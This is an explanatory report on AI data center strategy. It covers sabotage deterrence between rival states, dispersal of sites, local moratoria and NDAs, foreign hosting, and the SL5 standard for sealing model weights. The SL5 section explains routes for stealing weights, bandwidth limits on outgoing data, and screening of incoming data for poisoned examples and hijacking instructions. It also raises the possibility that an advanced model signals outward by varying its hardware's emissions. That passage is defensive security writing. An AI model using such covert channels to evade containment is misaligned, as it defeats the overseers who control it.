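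- **Thresholds.** No single event in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch, so a country could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, but they reply that most projections say months to years.
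- **Retaliation.** Wildeford and Delaney observe that nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who attacked and being able to hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison mistaken. MAIM works by disabling a project in advance, and a project can fear sabotage without knowing who would be behind it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. But Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American threat, from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage a data center. If fear of retaliation protects the power grid, it may also protect a power plant that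 supplies an AI project.

Expectations about what states may do are also changing. When Wildeford and Delaney wrote, they could describe missile attacks on data centers as far outside the norms of state behavior. Hendrycks and Khoja predicted that those norms would adapt. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centers, but during wars, and none is known to have been trying to stop a rival's lead in AI. Attacking another nuclear power in peacetime would be a much larger step.

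Some people in Washington are discussing that step openly. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the think tank Center for a New American Security, on what the United States could do if China were about to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human reasoning. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in a Chinese state-run newspaper, likened such talk to terrorism and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. Neither the report nor the editorial is government policy, but the editorial fits the critics' expectation that China would treat a physical strike as an act of war.

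Delaney's remaining premise is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war, which he also puts at about 60%. The RAND commentary questions whether it would have much reason to, since stopping its own programme would lose it roughly what an attack would. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats would still be useful against a rival that refused to stop. The rival would have to spend heavily on hardening, might choose less risky research methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. This reply concedes a good deal, because it describes a world in which deterrence has failed and the rival is building the hardened facilities that MAIM was supposed to discourage.

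Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere. Amazon's slow recovery in the Gulf suggests that physical attacks could still cause the delay Delaney has in mind, but a government that treated its AI project as a matter of national survival would probably rebuild faster than a cloud company in a war zone.

Delaney multiplies the probabilities of three premises, 70%, 60% and 60%, to get a probability of about 25% that sabotage, or the threat of it, will hold back AI development by at least six months. If each premise had a probability of 80%, the result would be 51%, and at 50% each it would be under 13%. People who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore disagree a great deal about whether to plan for an attack. Even 25% is high enough to matter when choosing a site that will cost tens of billions of dollars.

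### One large site or several

*Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) argues that very large AI campuses are likely to become high-value strategic targets. Mazarr recommends dividing the computers among several sites, along with concealment, active defence and spare capacity. How much dividing them helps depends on what the computers are used for.

Suppose an attacker strikes every site and has an 80% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. A single large site then has a 20% chance of surviving. With five equal sites, there is a 67% chance that at least one survives and can keep running some inference. But a training run that needs three of the five sites has only a 6% chance of continuing, compared with 20% at the single site. If the attacker's chance of disabling each site is only 30%, the single site has a 70% chance of surviving, and the dispersed training run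 has an 84% chance of continuing. In this example, dispersal makes training more likely to continue only if each site has a better than even chance of surviving.

The advantage for inference may become more important. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes government agencies, banks and hospitals using AI agents for complex tasks, which means an interruption at a data center could disrupt vital services. There are also technical limits on how well distant sites can train one model together.

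The calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. That may be roughly true of missiles, but a cyberattack can exploit the same flaw at every site at once. Five sites that use the same cooling software or the same brand of server controller may all fail together. Five sites also have more staff to vet than one and, if each holds the weights, more copies that could be stolen.

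Spreading a project across many sites forces an attacker to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues rank a strike on one data center as less escalatory than a large attack on many, which they count as broader hostilities. An enemy might risk one missile but not a campaign across a whole country. If it attacks all the sites anyway, the war will be larger and more people will live near a target. Dispersal therefore makes it harder to keep targets away from cities, unless every site is remote.

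A remote or buried site also makes a project harder to watch. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that states which value mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing centralised even when technology no longer requires it. They would stay easy to attack so that their rivals had less to fear.

### Whether secrecy invites attack

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" to superintelligence would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains how this could happen, although he presents it as a weakness of MAIM. (Hendrycks edits *AI Frontiers*, which also published his reply to Arnold.) In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and American intelligence mistakenly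 concludes that China is close to superintelligence. The United States sabotages the harmless project, and China retaliates.

A country can also underestimate a rival's progress, because better algorithms can speed up development without any new buildings or chips for a satellite to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American developers spent on comparable systems, senior US officials said they were surprised. Fear of missing something like this could push each side to attack early, especially if it believes the other is thinking the same way. A country that fears sabotage also has a reason to understate its progress, and a rival that discovers the deception will trust its statements even less.

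Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the race to superintelligence itself. They think MAIM would reduce the problem by giving states a reason to open their projects to inspection. That is plausible, but Arnold points out that access which reassures a rival could also help it steal secrets and catch up, so the leading country might refuse.

Wildeford and Delaney describe another option, in which the United States could harden its AI projects, promise massive retaliation for any attack, and make it hard for others to tell how advanced the projects are or where to strike. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than a MAIM policy without agreed red lines.

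Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while hiding, dispersing and hardening their own. He argues that Hendrycks and colleagues have the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on each side's confidence that its forces would survive a first strike, whereas MAIM requires each side to stay permanently exposed to one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise aims to discourage attack by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

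The comparison with nuclear forces has a limit. Missiles that survive a first strike can be used to retaliate, and each side wants the other to know that they exist. An AI project that survives an attack could go on to produce the superiority that the rival fears, so its survival may not reassure anyone. Mazarr's plan also has conflicting aims, since he wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. If China follows the same advice, both countries will learn less. He admits that trust between them is too low for promises to be enough.

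Mazarr can accept this because he expects slow and uneven progress. If superintelligence arrives gradually over many years, a rival has no deadline for attacking, and a hardened data center is a fairly ordinary precaution. But if a few months of automated research could settle who dominates the world, the same data center looks like preparation for seizing that dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country that hardens its projects while refusing to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions. After the strikes of 2026, however, an operator may want thicker walls simply because drones have destroyed other companies' buildings, and a rival may be unable to tell during construction whether the walls are for protection from such strikes or for a bid for dominance.

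## How do local opposition and foreign offers affect where data centers are built?

A developer that has chosen a defensible site still needs permission to build there. In the United States, the developer usually needs a zoning decision from a city or county, environmental permits from the state and a connection to the electricity grid. At each step, people outside the company can ask questions and sometimes refuse approval. Refusals became much more common in 2026, while some foreign governments offered quick approval, plentiful energy and money.

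Residents near a proposed data center ask about electricity bills, water, noise and tax breaks. A hearing can reveal that the site will draw 300 megawatts without revealing which AI model will run there, and separate laws cover what developers must disclose about their models. Still, power demand is a fair guide to how much computing a site can do, so a zoning file may be the first public evidence of an AI project's size.

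### Ballots and moratoria

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The most common kind was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, about a thirtieth of the estimate for Amazon's Indiana campus. Places that hold such votes tend to be places where opponents have already organised, so 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition. Still, CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* reports that the network's exit poll found big majorities against having a data center in their own community, a view most self-identified Republicans shared.

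Good evidence supports some of the complaints. The same CBS News article describes a Cornell University study of four major power grids from 2020 to 2025, which found that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices unevenly and that the cost fell hardest on poorer rural households. The benefits are harder to establish. Oracle's representatives promise 1,000 long-term jobs for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, while the Texas Tribune reported that about 100 people would be needed to run it. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, gives both figures and adds that local sales tax revenue was up by a third and rents by nearly half.

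Local governments mostly respond with a moratorium, a temporary halt on new applications while they write rules. They rarely go further because a permanent ban on a lawful use of land would almost certainly fail in court, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Loudoun County, Virginia, voted for a pause in September. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes four of the cities below, and The Insider and CBS News describe the other two.

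| City | Pause | Status after the November elections |
|---|---|---|
| Boise, Idaho | New "mega data centers" | In force since November 10, with no applications pending |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Rezoning and building applications | Extended to June 30, 2027 |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 135 days, after an 18-month version failed on a tied vote | Passed on October 20; talks on permanent rules continue |
| Marshalltown, Iowa | Four months, from August | Council still debating zoning rules |
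| Oregon City, Oregon | 120 days, from November 4 | In force, with no applications pending |
| Denton, Texas | 90 days | Newly adopted |

New York was the first state to impose a data center moratorium. In May, Governor Kathy Hochul had ruled out an outright pause, but on July 14 she signed an order that stops discretionary state environmental permits for any data center able to draw 50 megawatts or more. Sites that mainly serve purposes such as manufacturing, medical care or education are exempt. Hochul describes the pause as lasting about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline. It runs until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities.

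Hochul said the scale of 30 pending applications helped persuade her to support a pause, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, argued that the pause could stifle AI and cost New Yorkers. The state's technology industry trade group sided with Hochul because the legislature had approved a stricter bill in June. Hochul had not acted on that bill by late November and had until the end of the year to sign or veto it, as WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports. In Illinois, a bill to regulate data centers' power and water use and require them to disclose more to host communities failed to pass in the autumn session. CBS News' *Data center inaction* says the negotiators hoped to have new wording by December 18.

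### The Texas pause

Texas's change of course is more surprising because the state had courted the industry. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's electricity regulator and ERCOT, the operator of its main grid, to stop connecting new data centers until they had audited the applicants. Large users had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centers. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that each applicant had to disclose its financing and tax breaks, its power and water use, its plans to protect neighbours, and who owns and controls it.

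Much of that demand was never going to appear, as the regulator's chairman had already said in June. Kern points to a state law that makes developers disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, which suggests some had been applying in several places for a single project. The pause also had large gaps, since it didn't cover sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso, or projects that bring their own power, as Jacobs observes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers could face delays.

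The pause was, however, a very effective way to get information. Jacobs reports that the regulator had earlier asked 377 data center firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. Once a grid connection depended on answering, ERCOT received responses from 93% of 465 projects. The surveys differed, but the rise from 7% to 93% suggests that regulators learn most when they control something developers need.

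In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to hold back permits for data centers until the audit was complete. The agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, after hearing that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, but nobody had published the results. In La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, the campaign group Public Citizen objected that the agency was issuing permits without showing communities what the audit had found. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

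The grid pause was due to last until the audit was complete. ERCOT planned to report its findings on December 10, and the regulator planned to discuss them a week later. Whatever they decide may not last long, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa. She has promised a moratorium from the time she takes office in January until lawmakers pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

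### Nondisclosure agreements

Residents can't oppose a data center project they haven't heard of, and developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) before talks begin. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found NDAs in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia data center projects they surveyed. Uphaus reports in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that the Virginia agreements often cover a development's size and its power and water demand, and sometimes the company's name. Amazon's March 2023 agreement with Pima County, Arizona, went further and barred the county from revealing that the two were talking at all, except where public-records law required it, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026).

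WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026) describes one deal in Rapides Parish, Louisiana. State officials signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer Applied Digital in December 2024, and members of the local board that negotiated the deal signed in January 2026. The board approved a $3.6 billion campus on April 23, in a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a town hall in June, officials said an environmental study had found negligible effects but told residents they could not see it.

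Companies and officials give several reasons for the secrecy:

- **Competition between sites.** A developer comparing towns doesn't want each to know which properties it is considering. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, adds that developers want to hide likely tenants, financing and engineering designs.
- **Securities law.** Applied Digital's chief executive told NPR that news of a campus can move the share price, so an NDA protects officials from breaking insider-trading rules by accident. He also conceded that NDAs feel "sneaky to people."
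- **Frankness.** Louisiana's economic development secretary said companies share more, and with more officials, when they know it will stay private.
- **Later disclosure.** An Oracle executive told Bisnow that almost every project goes through a public process that brings out everything residents need, with or without an NDA.

The Rapides timetable counts against the last of these, since the public process there came after the decision. Critics object that the agreements stop elected officials from answering to voters. Five officials in different counties said NDAs had barred them from sharing information with constituents, according to *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025). Secrecy also helps a developer play counties off against each other, because only the developer knows what each has offered. In Farmington, Minnesota, officials signed more than six months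 before residents heard of the plan. An open-government advocate objected on legal grounds, telling the Minnesota Star Tribune in *Farmington residents couldn’t get answers about a proposed data center* (2025) that only a statute, not a contract, can make government data secret.

NDAs are evidently not essential. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, attracted a $10 billion data center without them and posted the full agreement online, along with the terms for water and power. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, and Amazon did so in October. OpenAI followed in November, with an exception for narrow business secrets, and Focal News' *Amazon, Microsoft, Google to end NDAs with local governments on data centers* (2026) lists Google among the companies ending or phasing out the practice. Three of these companies are publicly traded, which weakens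 the argument from securities law, though a single campus affects a small developer's share price more than Amazon's.

Saxena points out that the pledges don't always bind a company's partners, and that two confidentiality agreements signed by OpenAI's partners still cover its project in Wisconsin. Amazon has not said whether it will release governments from existing contracts.

None of the reasons listed above concerns protecting an AI system from thieves or saboteurs. Security can justify hiding some details, such as a drawing of where the chillers stand, which would help an attacker, but not the company's name or its tax breaks. Secrecy can also lead to a developer losing the site. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected Amazon's Project Blue, the subject of the Pima County contract. Boondoggle's *The Secret Cost of Data Centers*, an advocate's account, says a main complaint was how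 little residents and even officials knew. They had learned that Amazon was behind the project only because someone sent a document to a journalist by mistake.

### Why projects go abroad

A developer refused in one county will probably try another first. It can also build its own power plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection, as Chevron and Microsoft are doing in Texas. The analyst Neil Osnato told The Insider that restrictions may move individual projects but do not necessarily remove the demand for power. If enough American counties and states refuse projects or take years to decide, some data centers may be built abroad instead.

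Brookings lists local opposition as a constraint on American capacity, alongside slow grid connections, scarce equipment and a shortage of skilled builders. Other countries offer abundant energy, simpler permits, fast access to power and large subsidies. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can also use their state funds to invest in AI companies' infrastructure, which matters to developers that depend on private capital. In May 2025, more than a year before New York's moratorium, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier data centers in both countries, so opposition at home cannot be the main explanation for those agreements. Brookings names no project that left the United States because of local opposition, and says the country still connects new sites to power faster than most.

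How far a data center can move depends partly on what it does. If it runs inference for users who are waiting for a reply, it helps to be near them. Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a question and its answer spend at least 0.12 seconds travelling if each crosses 12,000 kilometers of cable. Someone reading a written reply would hardly notice. The delay is more annoying in a spoken conversation, and an AI agent that has to consult the user's computer 100 times in a row would lose at least 12 seconds.

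No user is waiting for a response during training, so the cluster can be on any continent with enough power, though its chips must be close to each other. When the run ends, sending a terabyte of weights back over a ten-gigabit-per-second link takes less than 15 minutes. Inference for research experiments, and any other large job that can finish overnight, can also run on a distant cluster.

The work that is easiest to send abroad is also the riskiest to host there. Brookings says the risks of foreign hosting are greatest for sites that develop frontier models, including those that run inference for research. A site that only serves customers has no checkpoints or training data to steal, but it still needs a copy of the weights. To avoid putting the weights there, the developer would have to serve those customers from elsewhere.

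### The risks of a foreign host

A Brookings paper describes four kinds of risk but does not estimate how likely or severe any of them is. It is meant to define questions for a nine-month research series.

The first risks of building abroad are espionage and sabotage, including covert access that would let an intruder watch or manipulate the AI. Both can also happen at home, but Brookings emphasises how much value a single building now holds and how quickly losing it could become a strategic disadvantage.

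A data center is subject to the law of the country it stands in, so that country's government may be able to compel the company to hand over data or change how it runs the site, without anyone having to break in. Even close allies have their own laws and intelligence services, and their interests differ from those of the United States. Encryption may limit what the company can hand over, but the host government can still pass new laws after the data center is built.

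The third risk is that a host country could use a data center as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, for example by holding up a permit for more power, since the company cannot easily move a finished campus. Brookings compares this risk to the world's dependence on chip factories in Taiwan, but doubts that AI data centers will ever be so concentrated. It also warns that the United States might have to take on new military commitments to defend such sites.

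Physical attack is the fourth risk, and the 2026 strikes in the Gulf showed that it is real. Air defences and reinforced buildings are expensive and may fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones. A host country can keep a promise of low taxes or fast permits, but it cannot guarantee that a third country will not attack.

### Spies in the next rack

In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Shah and Feldman (2026) describe the risks of colocation, in which a data center rents space to several companies at once. An American AI developer could share a room with a Chinese company that must obey Beijing's intelligence laws. Short-term contractors swap servers constantly, and one of them could plant a listening device or fit an altered part. Flaws in shared software or cooling systems sometimes let one tenant see or disrupt another's work.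 Shah and Feldman think these risks are greater overseas, where vacancies are scarce, tenants have little choice and landlords rarely disclose who else rents space.

They cite no case in which a spy stole model weights this way. Their figures also suggest that the danger is limited. Colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers worldwide but only about a fifth of computing capacity, so shared sites tend to be small, and the largest training runs need far more room than a few rented racks. A company that rents space abroad to serve its model to local customers seems more exposed, and it may guard that copy of the weights less carefully than the original.

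Under American law, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body that reviews foreign purchases, could block foreign ownership of data centers. The Commerce Department could ban equipment made by adversaries, and regulators could set minimum standards for site access, staff screening and hardware checks. The government has a poor record of using such powers. A 2024 proposal would have made American cloud providers verify who was training AI on their machines, and a January 2025 rule restricted where companies could store model weights and required separate servers for them. Shah and Feldman call both effectively dead. In early 2026, the Trump administration shelved the Commerce Department's draft limits on selling Chinese equipment to American data centers to avoid antagonising Beijing.

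Most of these tools are not available abroad. Shah and Feldman say companies operating there should at least find out who their neighbours are before signing a lease. They also want the United States to support secure data center hubs in other countries.

### Whether to build abroad

The case for building abroad rests on speed, money and reach. A developer that can get power in the Gulf next year gains little from a better-protected site in Ohio that opens three years later. Sites abroad also serve users there better, and allied countries that can rent American computing have less reason to turn to Chinese providers. WSOC TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026) reports that when Amazon gave up its NDAs, it defended the urgency of building by saying that the countries that lead in AI will shape it. But if leadership in AI matters that much to a country, so does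 control over the machines that produce it, and building abroad gives the host country some of that control.

Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's philanthropic arm, concludes that the useful question is which work can go to which country and on what conditions. That seems right, and the risks it lists suggest part of an answer. Inference for users in a stable allied country is easier to justify, because the developer can replace the site if it has spare chips elsewhere. Frontier training within reach of hostile drones is much harder to justify, especially if the host also owns part of the project.

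Moving a project abroad also changes who can oversee it. Suppose a developer abandons an American county after a hostile hearing and builds the same campus under a foreign government that promised quick permits. The county's residents can no longer use hearings, records requests or their votes to examine or influence the project. An audit like the one in Texas, which required projects to disclose their owners, no longer applies. People living near the new site may gain little oversight in return, since light regulation was part of the offer, but their government may gain a great deal, including legal powers over the operator that no American county had. It can use those powers without telling the public.

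## How is a site sealed so that model weights cannot leave it?

Thieves can take model weights out of a building over a cable, on a drive, as stray radio signals or with the help of someone who works there. A sealed site needs a barrier on each route. The most detailed public plan for such barriers is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026 as version 0.1. Its web edition, still version 0.1 after an update on June 4, lists 43 security requirements, called controls.

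A non-profit task force led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner wrote the draft. The task force wants American AI developers to be able to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale, within six months of deciding to. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart hoped to make this possible within three years, and the draft now gives 2028 or 2029 as the target. Around 100 specialists contributed to the technical work. Those credited include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though they don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

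The assumed attacker is the one RAND defined for SL5, with about 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, and access that its government built up over decades. The assumed user is an AI developer that has almost automated its own research. The whole design depends on the expectation that a model at that stage will earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers, because a company can afford to cut its best model off from the internet only if the most valuable users are already inside.

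The drafters themselves consider the timing tight, citing OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice does not reach SL5, and without a change of course AI will probably automate research before anyone reaches SL5. Version 0.1 therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. A finished SL5 site would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

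### An enclave inside an air-gapped network

The design places one network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 network, is air-gapped, which here means that the network as a whole has no connection to anything outside it. Developers use it to train models, run experiments and use the models internally. It can cover several sites, such as two data centers and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Every screen that gives access to the network must be in a hardened area, which rules out working from home.

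The SL5 network contains the weight enclaves, separate zones that hold the models the company has decided need this protection. Each enclave occupies a single building and is used only for work that needs the weights themselves: training, further training on special tasks, inference, and research into a model's internal workings. A researcher elsewhere on the SL5 network can send a question into an enclave and get an answer without having access to the weights.

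An enclave runs only approved code. Staff test each program and sign it cryptographically, and the AI chips run only programs with a valid signature. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside. The draft sets looser rules for the outer network so that AI systems can do research there. A model in the enclave can propose an experiment and write its code, which a confined machine outside the enclave then runs with few privileges and without a full human review.

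Outside data, such as new training text, first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for poisoned examples and for hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, and people review all or some of what the software flags. This screening is needed because an air gap alone would not stop poisoned text that the operator itself brings in.

### The limit on outgoing data

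In case an intruder gets through all this and controls a computer inside the enclave, the drafters also want a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, which should prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. A software limit would not be enough because an intruder could switch it off on a machine they controlled. A data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, would not work either, because it could let questions in but not answers out.

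The time a theft takes follows from the size of the file. Weights of W bytes contain 8W bits, so if the limit is B bits per second, a full copy needs at least

T = 8W / B seconds.

If outbound traffic is limited to one megabit per second, sending out one terabyte of weights (a trillion bytes) takes about 93 days.

The same limit determines how much useful work can leave. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and each token takes up 4 bytes, one stream of text needs 50 × 4 × 8 = 1,600 bits per second. A million such streams need 1.6 gigabits per second, which is enough to send out a terabyte in about 83 minutes. These figures are illustrative. The limit is left to each organisation to choose, according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

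| Limit on outgoing data | Text streams it can carry | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | 62 | 2.5 years |
| 1 megabit per second | 625 | 93 days |
| 16 megabits per second | 10,000 | 5.8 days |
| 1.6 gigabits per second | 1,000,000 | 83 minutes |

An operator can also choose a minimum delay and solve for the bandwidth limit, B = 8W / T. If stealing a terabyte should take at least a year, the limit is about 254 kilobits per second, enough for about 158 streams. Whether a year is long enough depends on how quickly the model goes out of date.

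The formula assumes that the thief can use the entire capacity. If legitimate answers take up 90% of it, the theft takes two and a half years instead of 93 days. Larger models also take longer to steal. A summary of *So you think you can airgap?* (Edher, 2026), a conference talk by an Anthropic engineer, describes the weights of the company's Claude models as several terabytes, and three terabytes would take 278 days at full capacity.

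A thief can shorten the time by shrinking the file. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's July 2026 draft, describes how AI chips increasingly work with 8-bit numbers where they used to need 16 bits or more. A thief who rounds 16-bit weights to 8 bits before sending them cuts the 93 days to about 46, and may still end up with a good model. A thief with access to copies in three enclaves could instead take a different third of the 16-bit weights from each and finish in 31 days. An operator should therefore set one limit for all its enclaves together, based on the smallest usable version of the model.

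The limit is most restrictive when the users are AI systems that write all day. If each of the 10,000 AI researchers in Hendrycks and colleagues' example sent out everything it wrote at 50 tokens a second, the enclave would need the 16 megabits per second in the table, and a terabyte could leave in under six days. The drafters suggest removing the model's "thinking" tokens, the working notes it writes before its answer. If these make up 90% of the text, the enclave would need only 1.6 megabits per second, and a terabyte would take 58 days to leave. They also suggest that the protected model could send out only high-level plans, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out.

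### When the limit fails

Limiting outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than all the data that legitimately has to leave. The document states this assumption and says that an operator who cannot meet it needs other controls. A public chatbot with a million simultaneous users doesn't meet it.

A limit on outgoing bandwidth gives a small model little protection, because 10 gigabytes of weights can leave in about 22 hours at one megabit per second. Research secrets can be smaller still, and the drafters count them among the assets that SL5 should protect. Even if the limit would keep a large model's weights from leaving for months, 100 megabytes of code for a new training method could leave in less than 14 minutes.

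A thief might also train an imitation of the model on its answers. In the 93 days it takes to copy a terabyte of weights, the enclave can send out a terabyte of ordinary answers, or about 250 billion tokens at 4 bytes each, which is a lot of training data. These answers go only to the rest of the SL5 network, so the thief would still have to get them across the air gap, but the enclave's limit on outgoing data would not stop the thief from collecting them. The drafters therefore list a model's outputs as something to protect separately.

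The limit applies only to network traffic, so it does not stop someone from walking out with a drive or picking up signals through a wall.

### Cables, rooms and radio signals

On each link between sites, SL5 network traffic must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row. The devices must come from different manufacturers, so that a flaw or hidden back door in one does not expose the traffic. Each must meet the third of four levels in the US government's standard for encryption hardware. Enclave traffic that leaves a hardened area must also travel through protected conduit with alarms, even if it is already encrypted. Ordinary rules for secret government facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic.

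The buildings follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where staff handle its most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell that muffles sound and has no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Motion sensors cover the interior, and guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secret material is locked away, or within 5 if it is not.

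To stop spies from reading computers' stray signals, the draft calls for radio shielding around the hardened area and filters on its power supply, and it bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Racks that process protected models get a second shield, which has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The second shield is there partly because an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. The draft cites no case of this, but the shield would be worth having against ordinary spies anyway.

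A data center is harder to seal like this than an office because so many cables, pipes and air ducts have to pass through its walls, and each needs an opening that doesn't break the shell. The drafters have not decided how much shielding the racks need, or how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several hardened areas share.

### Staff vetting

The company sorts staff into five sensitivity levels by what they can access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances, but the company may check the answers only against sources a private employer can lawfully use. At the two highest levels, it also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

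Staff obligations grow with access. Level 3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, level 4 staff must give notice of their travel, and level 5 staff must accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Only level 5 staff may enter a hardened area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from level 5, so bribing or threatening a single employee should not be enough to get the weights out.

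A state that can spend $1 billion could try to recruit two insiders. The drafters doubt that private vetting can keep out such a state's agents, and they leave open whether developers will need government help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law. They also don't know how to vet foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring they have in mind.

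The escort rules may require more staff than they appear to. Guo and Tomlinson describe AI data centers in which hardware fails every day, and sometimes every hour. If an outside technician comes to replace it, a level 5 employee has to stay with them throughout and record what they do. A large campus would therefore need many people whom the company trusts with its most valuable secret, partly to supervise repairs.

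### What the chips must do

In an ordinary AI server, a general-purpose processor called the host manages the AI chips and can read their memory, so an intruder who takes over the host may be able to copy the weights. There are many ways to take it over. Guo and Tomlinson point to the small management controllers on server boards, which work below the operating system and can change how a machine starts up. An attacker with that access can plant malicious code that survives a complete reinstallation of the software.

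One proposal is for AI chips that don't rely on the host computer. Data would arrive encrypted, and the chip would block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data. It would restore access only after finishing its calculations and encrypting the results. Traffic between chips would be encrypted too. Each chip would have a secret key installed at the factory, which it could use for attestation, a cryptographic proof of what the hardware is and what software it is running. Because the data must be unencrypted during the calculations, the chip would also have to detect physical tampering, and might respond by erasing what it holds.

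Chips on the market do only part of this. The SL5 draft gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose memory protection still depends on a secure area of the host's processor. Commercial designs also aren't meant to withstand physical attack, while SL5 assumes an attacker who may have physical possession of the chip.

Even if every operation's signature is checked, an intruder who controls the host might run approved operations, each harmless on its own, in an order that copies out secret data. One possible remedy is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. A developer could also merge many small operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of blocks leaks anything. This would avoid waiting for a chip maker but make the developer's own software more complicated. It is unclear whether either method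 can handle real training and inference.

Manufacturers have to include most of these features in a chip's design before it goes to the factory, and developing them takes years. Buyers who want them by 2028 have to influence designs that are already under way. The task force lists the availability of suitable chips among its open questions, and developers may control this part of the plan least. Buyers also have to trust the factory, because a change there could defeat every other protection. The drafters recommend X-ray inspection and electrical tests on critical parts, and note that the US government's programme of trusted chip suppliers is closed to companies without a government contract.

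### What sealing costs

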